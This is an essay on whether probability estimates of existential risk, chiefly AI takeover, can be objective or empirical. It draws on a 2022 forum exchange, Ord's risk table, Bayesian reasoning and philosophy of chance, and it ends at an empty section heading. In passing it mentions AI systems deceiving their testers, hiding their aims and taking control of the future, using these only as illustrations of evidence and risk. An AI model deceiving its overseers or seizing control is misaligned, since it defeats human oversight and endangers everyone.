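# Can probability estimates for existential risk be wholly objective or empirical?

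## The question and the ideas it needs

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable tyranny. None has happened, but philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers still estimate their probabilities. A 10% risk of a takeover by AI systems looks like the same kind of measurement as a 10% risk of rain, and people often treat it as a matter of fact while treating claims about what the living owe to future generations as matters of opinion. How far these estimates should be treated as fact depends mostly on what kind of claim a probability is and how far evidence can determine it, though values also influence the estimates, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss.

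### The 2022 exchange

The question came up in this form in an argument about how to recruit people to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its introductory courses often included longtermism, roughly the view that future people matter as much as present ones and that there could be a great many of them. In *Post 45*, Neel Nanda (2022), an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, called this an unnecessary distraction. Nanda thought two claims could persuade people without moral philosophy: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within Nanda's lifetime, and biological threats, above all engineered disease, have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda argued that, on most moral views, risks of that size are reason enough to act.

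Both figures are lower bounds. Nanda's own best guess for AI was 10 to 20%. Nanda reaches the lower bounds in a typical way, starting from things that observation supports. Evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, so engineers may well do better; gorillas survive largely because humans let them; and specifying the right objective for an AI system is notoriously hard. On the biological side, COVID killed 15 million people, and some laboratories have tried to breed avian flu that passes between humans. Counting these things doesn't produce a percentage. Nanda settles on 1% for AI after finding the story "sufficiently plausible" to be happy with at least that figure, and on 0.1% for biological risk because it "seems like a reasonable lower bound".

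Nanda reposted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, "x-risk" being short for existential risk. One objection was that longtermism is more than a distraction, because it can change which problem a person puts first. Nanda answered that most such disagreements "boil down to empirical cruxes not moral ones". A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. For example, some people prioritize climate change because they are sure it is an existential risk. Nanda thinks they are wrong, and thinks the way to settle it is to discuss how bad climate change will get, without bringing in future generations. Nanda then claimed that the empirical claims about existential risk are "much more objective than the moral claims" about future people. This is the claim at issue, called Nanda's comparison for short.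 Nanda did not believe that anyone could make objectively convincing arguments in moral philosophy.

The reply came from a commenter who signed later comments in the same conversation as Mau. Mau accepted the comparison but doubted that it mattered, because an argument only has to convince its audience. Mau also did not think the empirical case looked easier to make, since Nanda's argument about AI ran to more than a page, while the argument for longtermism takes a couple of sentences. In a bracketed tangent, Mau also asked "whether arguments over subjective probabilities can be entirely objective/empirical". Nanda answered Mau's other points at some length but did not address that question.

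Mau's question sets a much higher bar than Nanda's comparison, because "entirely" rules out any judgement, whereas one kind of claim can be "much more objective" than another and still involve some. A person can accept the comparison and still answer no to the question, and Mau's wording suggests that position.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter named Kirsten saw no reason to believe 1% over 0.001% when people say "even if there's a 1% chance" and offer no other evidence. Nanda asked whether the objection was to vague intuition, as opposed to careful thought that ends at 1%. Kirsten said it was, and found it "totally reasonable" to act on a 1% estimate reached through careful thought. So the same figure can be worthless or respectable depending on what supports it, and explaining that difference requires some vocabulary.

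### What a probability of AI takeover is about

Three separate matters shelter under the phrase "the probability of AI takeover".

The event in question is AI systems taking control of the future away from humans. It will either happen or not, so the outcome itself will not be a percentage.

An event may also have a chance, meaning a probability that belongs to the world itself, regardless of what anyone believes or knows. For example, *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, part of an online debate about the use of probability, includes the view that a coin's probability of landing heads is a property of the coin, which anyone can measure by tossing it many times. Philosophers of probability disagree about whether a one-off event such as an AI takeover has a chance in this sense.

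Probability can also refer to confidence. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. An evidential probability is the degree of belief that a given body of evidence supports, whether or not anyone holds it. The two differ whenever someone believes a claim more or less firmly than the evidence warrants.

A coin that has already landed shows how all of these can differ. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before looking. The chance of heads was one half before the toss, but now it is either one or zero. The person who tossed it should still have a credence of one half, because their evidence has not changed. A friend who peeked has more evidence and should be nearly certain which side is up. A gambler who feels sure of tails without any evidence has a credence of almost zero in heads, but the evidential probability of heads for that gambler is still one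 half.

The distinction affects what people are arguing about when one puts the probability of AI takeover at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If each is only reporting a credence, both reports can be true, and there is no dispute to settle. A psychologist could study those credences empirically, but readers of Nanda's post presumably wanted to know how worried the evidence should make them. As claims about evidential probability, the two figures conflict, at least if both people have the same evidence and it supports only one answer.

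### Ord's estimates

The best-known such estimates are in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gave his best estimate of the probability that each of several hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
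| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

Ord said that his figures are evidential probabilities, meaning the credence that humanity ought to have in light of its best evidence. He described this as the familiar kind of probability that courtrooms, banks and betting shops use. Long-run frequency would not work, he argued in the book, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once and stays unprecedented until it is too late, and the fact that none has happened yet does not make the probability exactly zero. The statistician Leonard Savage had made the general point against theories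 that tie probability to the world. *Unsolicited Discussion on Statistics, Epistemology, and Objective Bayesianism* quotes his objection that, on such views, probabilities "can apply fruitfully only to repetitive events".

Ord did not claim that his estimates were wholly objective. "Don't take these numbers to be completely objective," he wrote in a passage of his book quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA 2020). He said much the same in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), explaining that he had tried to keep the scientific numbers, the ones "you can stand by", apart from his "own subjective estimates" in the table. Even the risk from asteroids needs both kinds of number. Astronomers can say how often a rock more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth, but whether people who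 had stockpiled food would survive the impact is a much looser judgement. Ord did not expect the few pages he spent on each hazard to compel readers to accept his figure.

Ord gave figures because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these dangers and call them "serious" without saying whether that meant one in a million or one in ten. Elsewhere in the book, he says of people who avoid numbers for fear of commitment, "I'd love to be pinned down", since a definite figure gives others something to correct. An estimate can be useful in this way without being an objective finding.

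Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 1 in 10 for AI could be anywhere from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. MichaelA found this surprisingly precise for such a subject and thought that uncertainty about orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of research. MichaelA also could not tell which event the AI estimate describes. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled world and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, and the 1 in 10 might or might not include these. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

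Ord's numbers also include a forecast of how people will behave. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks. He estimated 1 in 6 because he expected people to respond, partly to warnings such as his own.

The table is a snapshot of 2020, and *The Precipice revisited* (Ord 2024) returns to four of the largest risks. The lecture's abstract gives two reasons for being less worried about climate change: progress in controlling carbon emissions, and a better understanding of climate sensitivity, which is how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide brings. Evidential probability can fall for either reason. A chance, if there is one, can fall only for the first, because learning more about climate sensitivity changes what people know about the climate but not the climate itself.

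The blogger Vaden Masrani objected that credences measure nothing very important, because they are detached from the objective probabilities that people want to know. Mauricio, in *Response to 'Philosophy of Probability II'*, replied that this objection fails if people form their credences in ways that track objective probabilities, for instance by using recorded frequencies where these exist. Mauricio added that people can only act on their credences anyway, so they may as well improve them. This second reply seems right to me as far as it goes. The first is harder to defend for extinction, because it needs an objective probability for the credence to track, and we lack frequencies for extinction.

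### The rules of probability and Bayes' theorem

All probabilities follow the same few rules. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, and a certainty has probability 1. If two outcomes cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities, so a 10% probability of catastrophe implies a 90% probability of no catastrophe. The probability that two things both occur is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Ord's figure for AI is a product of this kind. He put the probability that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, relying on the overall view of experts in the field. He put the probability that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20%, and multiplying the two gives 10%.

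Multiplication also gives a rough check on Ord's total. If the hazards in the table were independent, the probability of escaping them all would be 0.9 for AI, times 29/30 for engineered pandemics, and so on. The product is about 0.82, which leaves a risk of about 18%, close to his 1 in 6.

These rules constrain how a person's probabilities relate to one another, but they do not determine the starting numbers. Someone who assigned 5% and 2% to Ord's two steps would get 0.1% and would follow the rules just as well as he does.

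Bayes' theorem says how a probability should change when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false: a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The credence that someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The theorem then reads:

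new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a flat battery is to blame in one out of five cases where a car will not start, the prior odds of a flat battery are 1 to 4. The driver switches on the headlights and finds them dim. If headlights are dim in 80% of cases with a flat battery and in 10% of cases with some other fault, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives new odds of 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the probability of a flat battery rises from 20% to about 67%.

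A garage could check every number in that example against its records, but nobody has such records for AI takeover. A researcher who watches an AI system deceive its testers has made a real observation. To use it in the theorem, though, the researcher must also say how much more probable that behaviour is in a world heading for takeover than in one that is not, and there is no set of past worlds to count from.

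Odds also show how much evidence separates two estimates. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and remarked that a sceptic's estimate of 1 in 100 would not be so distant, since it does not take much evidence to move a person from one to the other. Moving from odds of 1:99 to 1:9 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, not much more than the dim headlights provided.

A wider gap appears in a review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, which notes that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that a reader who thinks this calls for more scepticism could end up with a total risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 6. Moving from the lower figure to the higher requires a likelihood ratio of about 200. The reviewer reasonably counts how sceptical to be among the urgent questions of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Two people could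 agree on every observation about AI, viruses and volcanoes and still differ by that much, because they disagree about how much to trust an argument when there is so little to check it against.

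## What "objective" and "empirical" can mean

In the comments on *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Mau said that the notion of an "objectively convincing" argument seemed confused. Nanda did not address this, and neither of them defined "objective". The word has several meanings, and an estimate of extinction risk can be objective in one sense but not in another.

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas distinguished eight senses of "objective" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004). She argued that none of them reduces to any other, and that they share mostly a rhetorical force: "I endorse this and you should too". She quotes the historian Lorraine Daston's remark that people "slide effortlessly" from the objective truth of a claim to the objective procedures behind it, and from there to the objective manner of the researcher. In *Beyond subjective and objective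 in statistics* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig proposed replacing the word with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. Robert (2017), in *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, doubted that new terms would make things any clearer to everyday users. Nanda's comparison uses the word "objective", and at least five of its senses matter for probabilities of extinction.

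### Five senses of "objective"

In the most basic sense, a claim is objective if it is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Philosophers call such claims mind-independent. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature does not depend on how either of them feels, as Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. A claim can be objective in this sense even if nobody can check it. The number of fish in the Atlantic at noon on the day Julius Caesar died was either odd or even, but nobody will ever find out which. Douglas left knowledge "independent of all human thought" off her list because nobody can tell when they have it.

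A much more demanding sense of "objective" requires the evidence to fix the answer, so that all rational people who share the evidence agree. Suppose the police find Jones's fingerprints on a murder weapon. Reiss and Sprenger note that Jones may still be innocent and have used it as a kitchen knife. Two jurors who hear the same testimony but assign different probabilities to Jones's guilt can both have reasoned well only if the evidence does not fix that probability. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on "good sense" to decide what an experimental result means for a theory. According to Reiss and Sprenger, every attempt to replace good sense with an agreed rule has failed, though the philosopher John Norton argues that background facts about the subject can justify such inferences without any value judgement.

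It is easier to find out whether people agree in practice, because someone can ask them. Douglas uses the term "concordant objectivity" for cases where competent observers give the same answer when polled separately. But a whole group may share an illusion, or share values that lead everyone to overlook the same thing, and whoever decides which observers are competent can produce agreement by leaving out people who would have disagreed. Disagreement does not prove that the evidence leaves the answer open, because some people may have reasoned incorrectly. Robert did not see consensus as a necessary virtue.

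A result can also count as objective because it comes from an open method that anyone can repeat. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test, where everyone who marks a paper with the same key gets the same score. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces a related ideal through the history of scientific atlases. Until the early nineteenth century, atlas makers took pride in using their own judgement to pick or draw a typical specimen. Their successors came to distrust judgement and used photographs and self-recording instruments to keep their expectations from influencing the images. Both groups cared about accuracy, but avoiding judgement could make an atlas less accurate, since an experienced anatomist's drawing may show what livers are generally like better than a photograph of one liver.

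People who use the same open method will get the same answer only if they also use the same inputs. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...*, write that "clarity does not imply objectivity" and describe two attempts to estimate the risk that laboratory work on more dangerous strains of influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the probability that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the probability that biosecurity then fails, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

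Finally, people call a claim objective when it is free of value judgements, or views about what is good, bad or worth caring about. Douglas distinguishes this from detachment, which only forbids treating a wish that something were true as evidence for it. A detached scientist can still decide that missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. Repeatable methods can also have values built into them. The Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would happen automatically, without political bargaining. Anyone who applies the formula gets the same figure, but consumer-price indices rest on the contested ethical claim that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer.

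### Two senses of "empirical"

A claim can be empirical in the sense that it is about the observable world, or in the sense that observation can settle it. The two usually go together, as in a claim about the length of a table. But a claim about how many fish were in the Atlantic on the day Caesar died is empirical only in the first sense, and so is the claim that AI systems will take control of the future this century. People could observe a takeover if it happened, but nothing they can observe now settles whether it will.

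Douglas describes two ways observation can make a result hard to doubt. One is that people can use the result as a tool. Scientists who use electrons in a microscope to image other things do not doubt that electrons exist. The other is that several independent methods can lead to the same result, as when a birdwatcher identifies a species by its colouring and then hears the matching song. Researchers can do something similar for narrower claims about AI, such as whether a particular system deceives its testers. They may find the same deception with several different tests, or learn enough about its cause to switch it on and off. They cannot do either with an AI takeover that has not happened, so they have to infer its probability from the narrower findings.

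The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two concepts of probability. One is long-run relative frequency, such as how often members of some group develop lung cancer. The other is evidential probability, which is how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, contrasts the first, which is empirical, with the second, which is not. Carnap held that a statement of evidential probability is true or false by logic alone, rather like a sum. If he was right, "the present evidence gives AI takeover a probability of 10%" is not an empirical claim in either sense, even though the evidence is empirical and the takeover would be an observable event.

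Many Bayesians have since abandoned Carnap's view and treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, whose starting values can be anything from 0 to 1. But the distinction Carnap drew does not depend on his logic. Observation supplies the evidence, and how strongly that evidence supports a conclusion is a separate question.

### Four claims compared

Four claims illustrate the differences. The first is that a coin that has landed heads in half of several thousand tosses has a probability of one half of landing heads on the next. The second is that a large asteroid has some stated small probability of hitting the Earth this century. The third is that AI takeover this century has a probability of 10%, and the fourth is that extinction would be bad.

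| Sense | Fair coin | Large asteroid impact | AI takeover this century | "Extinction would be bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false whatever anyone thinks | Yes | Yes | Yes for the event, disputed for the 10% | Disputed |
| The evidence fixes it | Yes, very nearly | Within a fairly narrow range | Disputed | Disputed |
| People agree on it | Yes | Mostly, among those who study it | No | Mostly |
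| An open, repeatable method produces it | Yes, tossing and counting | Yes, given a steady rate of impacts | Only the arithmetic | No |
| Free of value judgements | Yes | Yes, or nearly | Disputed | No |
| Empirical: about the observable world | Yes | Yes | Yes for the event, disputed for the 10% | Only in part |
| Empirical: observation settles it | Yes, very nearly | Largely | No | No |

The asteroid estimate is almost as objective as the coin estimate, but it also requires assuming that the underlying rate of impacts has stayed the same. Researchers use that assumption to turn the dates of past impacts into an annual probability. The assumption is reasonable, and people who share it will get similar answers from the same record.

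An AI takeover would be a mind-independent event, which makes the whole subject look factual, but whether Ord's 10% estimate is also mind-independent depends on what kind of probability it is. As for the method, anyone can repeat his multiplication of 50% by 20%, but no procedure leads different people to those two inputs.

The moral claim is partly about observable things, since extinction would involve many deaths and the end of human births. But observing these things would not show that extinction was bad, at least on most people's understanding of "bad". People still seem to agree more about the moral claim than about the AI estimate. Later in the same thread, Nanda suggested that people mostly accept that "extinction sure is bad", but are less certain of more sweeping claims, such as that almost all value lies in the far future. Mau had never met anyone working on these risks who admitted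 to relying on other people for the philosophy, but had often heard that people were unsure or confused about the empirical claims. These are two people's impressions, not a survey. Agreement also depends heavily on how strong a claim is. More people would presumably accept that the risk from AI is at least 1% than that it is 10%, just as more would accept that extinction is bad than that future people matter as much as present ones.

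### Nanda's comparison as an argument

Nanda did not set out the reasoning behind the comparison step by step. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Disputes over existential risk turn mainly on probabilities.
2. Those probabilities are matters of fact.
3. Evidence can settle matters of fact in a way that commands agreement.
4. Evidence cannot settle moral claims in that way.
5. So the empirical cruxes are more objective than the moral ones.

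Premise 1 is an empirical claim about what people's disputes depend on, so it needs no sense of "objective", and a good survey could come close to settling it. Nanda relied on personal experience, having often met people who thought work on AI safety was delusional, but very rarely anyone who agreed about how important AI and biological risks were and still put another problem first. Nanda allowed that this experience might be biased, and that people who put animal welfare first might be an exception.

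Premise 2 requires the probabilities to be mind-independent. Chances meet this requirement, and so do evidential probabilities if they measure what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls "objective evidential support relations". If the probabilities are only credences, the premise is true only as a claim about the people who hold those credences.

Premise 3 requires more. Evidence settles a question only if it determines the answer, and the result commands agreement only if people also come to accept it in practice. An open method usually leads people to accept the answer the evidence determines, because they can check each other's work. The premise therefore also relies on the stronger sense of "empirical", in which observation settles the matter, or comes close. These conditions all hold for the coin and, more or less, for the asteroid.

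To make a valid comparison, premise 4 has to deny moral claims the same properties that premise 3 grants to matters of fact. People often defend premise 4 on other grounds. They may say that nothing makes a moral claim true apart from what people think, but that concerns mind-independence. They may also say that moral claims are value judgements. Nobody disputes this, but it does not show that rational people who considered the same reasons would still disagree about moral claims.

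The argument is most likely to go wrong over the phrase "matters of fact", which must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3 for the conclusion to follow. If a matter of fact is anything true or false regardless of opinion, premise 2 is plausible but premise 3 is false, because the number of fish in the Atlantic is a matter of fact and no evidence will settle it. If a matter of fact is something evidence can settle, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 2 becomes the claim that evidence can settle the probability of AI takeover, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

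Someone making this argument may also treat the percentage as factual because whether a takeover happens is a factual matter. They may also apply a double standard, judging empirical claims by the agreement that ideal evidence would produce and moral claims by the disputes people actually have.

To avoid these shifts, a defender of Nanda's comparison has to choose one sense of "objective" and apply it to both sides. If it means free of value judgements, the comparison is easy to defend, at least if the estimates involve fewer value judgements than the moral claims do, but it then amounts to little more than the point that moral claims involve value judgements. If it means that people agree in practice, the comparison depends on which claims one picks. The version most worth defending is that evidence constrains what a rational person can believe about the probability of AI takeover more tightly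 than reasons of any kind constrain what such a person can believe about the value of future people. This version would be much easier to defend if AI takeover had a chance that evidence could reveal, as a radium atom has a chance of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

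## Whether AI takeover has a physical probability

Physicists can measure a radium atom's chance of decaying by counting how many atoms in a large sample decay. But there is only one Earth on which AI systems might take over this century. A takeover may still have a physical probability that an estimate could get right or wrong, depending on what physical probabilities are. Philosophers have mostly taken them to be frequencies, tendencies, or part of the best summary of everything that happens.

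### Chances as frequencies

The simplest account of physical probability is finite frequentism, on which the probability of an outcome is the proportion of actual cases in which it occurs. The logician John Venn gave this account in 1876. Discussing the share of boys and girls among births, he concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". On this view, anyone who can count the cases can work out the probability.

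Finite frequentism works badly for events that happen only once. It implies that a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however bent it is, and that a coin never tossed has no probability of heads. If the class of cases contains only this century on Earth, the probability of AI takeover is 1 if a takeover happens and 0 if it doesn't, so an estimate of 10% must be wrong. If the class is civilisations that have built AI systems more capable than themselves, nobody knows of any to count. A wider class, such as all new technologies, gives a number, but a different class would give a different number.

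The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997. Probably the most damaging, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that frequencies are evidence about chances and can mislead, so they can't be the chances themselves. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten. If the probability were the frequency, as finite frequentism holds, that coin would have a 90% probability of heads, and every coin tossed an odd number of times would be biased.

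Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, considers another flaw more serious. He imagines a country that lasts 800 years and has 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. This 10% frequency is an accident, and further elections would not have been particularly likely to preserve it. His test for a real chance is whether the frequency would have stayed about the same with more cases or in slightly different circumstances, as it would for coin tosses. Someone who counted how often past technologies had escaped human control would have to show that this frequency passes the test before treating it as a measurement of a chance.

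Richard von Mises defined probability as the frequency that an outcome would approach in an infinite sequence of trials, so the frequency in any finite run can differ from the probability. He accepted that single events have no probability under this definition. The phrase "probability of death", he wrote, "has no meaning at all for us" when it refers to one person. AI takeover would likewise have no probability, so neither 1% nor 10% could be correct.

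A frequentist might reply by defining the probability of takeover as its frequency across endless imagined reruns of this century. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, objects that repeating an event forever might produce any of countless sequences, so there is no one sequence that would result. Hájek, in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, also rejects definitions of this kind. Someone would also have to decide what stays the same in each rerun. If every atom starts in the same place and the laws of nature are deterministic, every rerun ends the same way. If the starting conditions vary, the frequency of takeover depends on how they vary, and nothing about the actual century determines that.

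### Chances as tendencies

Karl Popper wanted probabilities for single events because quantum mechanics seemed to require them. He proposed that a chance is a propensity, which is a physical situation's tendency to produce an outcome. In his early version, the tendency belongs to a repeatable experiment and shows up as a long-run frequency, which brings back the problem of repetition. He and others later allowed a tendency to belong to a particular situation. On that view, the present state of AI development could have a tendency of definite strength to end in takeover.

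A physical probability of AI takeover would change over time. Lewis illustrates this kind of change with a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might start at 42%, fall to 26% after some bad turns, rise to 78%, and become 100% when the person arrives at 11:49. The chance of AI takeover would likewise rise and fall as companies build new systems and governments pass laws. Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 10 and a very different estimate today could both be correct for their dates.

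Even if AI takeover has a physical probability, it is hard to see how anyone could find out what it is. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable, and calls them "metaphysical rather than scientific". Whether or not a takeover happens this century, the result will be compatible with a propensity of 1%, 10% or 60%. People can estimate a coin's propensity to land heads by tossing it repeatedly, but they can't rerun the century. Learning how AI systems work could still favour one figure over another, but only through likelihood ratios that nobody can check against past cases.

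### Chances as part of the best summary

Lewis later proposed an account that doesn't need tendencies. It considers all the ways of summarising the whole history of the universe, including the future. A good summary is simple and covers a lot. If it includes probabilities, it should also fit, meaning that it makes what actually happened fairly probable. Improving a summary in one of these respects can make it worse in another. A list of every coin toss leaves nothing out, but "half of tosses land heads" is far simpler and almost as useful. For Lewis, the laws of nature are the regularities in the best summary, and chances are the probabilities those laws give. Even if only one atom of some kind ever exists, it can have a chance of decaying, because a law about atoms in general may cover it.

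Such a summary might cover AI takeover in two ways. One is through fundamental physics. Barry Loewer and David Albert have proposed a theory, nicknamed the Mentaculus, that combines the laws of motion with a highly ordered early universe and a probability distribution over the ways its particles could have started out. *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism* sets out an argument that the Mentaculus assigns a probability to everything the laws of nature allow. AI takeover would then have a probability, but nobody could calculate it, because they would have to work out which arrangements of particles lead to a takeover.

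The other way is through patterns that people can observe. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, keeps Lewis's idea of a best summary but drops the requirement that chances come from laws. Hoefer's summary is meant for creatures like us, and it includes chances for coins, trains and diseases. Each chance needs a well-defined set-up whose outcomes form a stable pattern. For example, his 09:37 train has an objective chance of being on time if its arrival times vary randomly and their distribution stays much the same from month to month. If the train is nearly always late on Fridays and the pattern also keeps shifting over the years, it still has an overall frequency of being on time, but probably no objective chance. Hoefer also doubts that each person has a personal chance of getting cancer. He argues that even if physics implied one, it "may as well not exist" for science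 and policy, because nobody could ever know it.

The case for a physical probability looks much weaker for AI takeover than for the train. Takeover is a single event, and the set-up changes every time someone builds a more capable system. Hoefer does allow chances without a track record, though. Perhaps nobody has ever built a roulette wheel with 43 slots, but he is confident that each slot would have a chance of 1/43, because the wheel would share its symmetry and mechanism with many others. Applying the same reasoning to takeover would require a family of events that resemble it about as closely as roulette wheels resemble each other, and I don't know of one.

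Physical probabilities are more plausible for narrower questions about AI. If one system deceives its testers in a stable proportion of thousands of identical tests, that proportion could count as a chance on Hoefer's account.

### Determinism and dice

A separate worry is that if determinism is true, the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future, so whether AI systems will take over is already settled. The philosopher Nina Emery illustrates this worry with a horse race. If Always Dreaming is already bound to win the Kentucky Derby, it seems odd to say that Classic Empire has a 1/2 chance of winning.

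Lewis thought that determinism ruled out all chances except 0 and 1. Schaffer defends the same conclusion in *Deterministic Chance?*, arguing that no other probabilities in a deterministic world could have the right connections to credence, possibility and causation. Glynn (2010) replies in *Deterministic Chance* that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws even in deterministic worlds, and that the probabilities in these laws meet all the requirements for chance. Briggs points out in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance* that such chances seem to be everywhere in casinos and evolutionary theory. Quantum mechanics does not settle the dispute, because one version of it, Bohmian mechanics, is fully deterministic.

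Casinos make steady money whichever side is right about the word "chance", and Strevens explains how they could do so in a deterministic world. On a wheel with equal numbers of red and black sections of equal size, the result depends on how fast the croupier spins it. Slight increases in speed switch the result back and forth between red and black, so about half the speeds in any small range lead to red. The croupier's speeds can cluster around almost any value, but as long as they spread fairly smoothly over many of these small ranges, about half of a long series of spins will stop on red. If a third of the sections were red, about a third of the spins would stop on red.

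This depends on how people spin the wheel as well as on the wheel. Hoefer describes a coin-flipping machine so precise, and so well shielded from bumps and draughts, that the coin nearly always lands heads. Philosophers also disagree about where the smooth spread comes from. Strevens relies on the speeds of actual spins, while Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, relies on reasonable initial credences about those speeds. If Gallow is right, even a roulette wheel's chances depend partly on what it is reasonable to believe.

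Human affairs may sometimes work in a similar way. *Mechanistic Social Probability* (Abrams, 2012) explores how individual choices and varying circumstances produce stable social patterns. Small accidents could affect AI development, such as whether a tired engineer notices a fault before a company releases a system. But sensitivity to small differences isn't enough to produce a stable probability. The wheel has one because every small range of speeds contains the same mixture of red and black, and nobody has shown anything like that for AI. Nearly every path from here may avoid a takeover if it is easy to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, but most may end in one if it is extremely hard. Much of the uncertainty is about what share of paths lead to takeover, and there won't be a long series of trials to reveal it.

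### Matching credence to chance

Lewis thought that what we know about chance comes down to its connection with credence. His Principal Principle is that a person who knows an event's chance, and has no more direct information about whether it happens, should have a credence equal to that chance. In symbols:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is any reasonable initial credence, A is the event, X is the claim that A's chance is x, and E is the person's other evidence. E must be admissible, which means that it bears on A only through A's chance. Suppose someone is certain that a coin is fair and then learns that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If they remain certain, their credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50%. A reliable witness's report that this toss landed heads would be inadmissible, because it bears on the outcome directly.

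Hoefer defends the principle by its results. Suppose an outcome occurs in about 30% of a great many cases, in a stable but random-looking pattern. Someone guessing its frequency over many shorter runs will usually do better with 30% than with any other fixed number. Someone who holds a credence of 30% throughout a run holds it about each case in the run, so Hoefer thinks it is also reasonable for a single case. This justifies a credence about the next toss of a coin, which belongs to a long series, but the argument doesn't extend to AI takeover, because it belongs to no such series.

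People can use the principle without knowing the chance. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

An estimate of AI takeover could have the same structure. Suppose a researcher has 20% credence that advanced AI is very hard to control, which would make the chance of takeover 45%, and 80% credence that it is fairly easy to control, which would make the chance 1.25%. The weighted average is 10%, although the researcher is certain that the chance is not 10%. A determinist who thinks the chance is already 0 or 1 can reach the same figure by having 10% credence that it is 1.

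Even if AI takeover has a physical probability, most estimates of it depend partly on how a person divides their credence between hypotheses such as "very hard" and "fairly easy", which the Principal Principle doesn't determine. If AI takeover has no physical probability, the principle doesn't apply, and the whole estimate has to rest on something else.

### De Finetti's denial

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that even coins and dice have objective probabilities. On this view, as Strevens describes it, people who assign a probability to an outcome project their own degrees of belief onto the world. Strevens replies that this only rephrases the question, because de Finetti's followers still have to say which physical facts make such projections scientifically useful. His reply is good for roulette wheels, where the mechanism explains why a probability of one half works so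 well, but much weaker for AI takeover, where nobody has found a comparable mechanism. De Finetti could therefore be wrong about dice but right that AI takeover has no objective probability.

But evidence can support an estimate even when there is no physical probability for the estimate to match. Jones either committed the murder or didn't, but his fingerprints on the weapon still make his guilt more probable. Similarly, learning that AI systems hide their aims from testers is a reason to raise an estimate of takeover, and a reliable way of catching them would be a reason to lower it. De Finetti could accept this, since people who start with different credences can all revise them consistently. As evidential probabilities, Ord's figures require the evidence not only to move everyone's estimates in the same direction but also to limit where those estimates can reasonably end up.

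## How far past cases and models can fix the number

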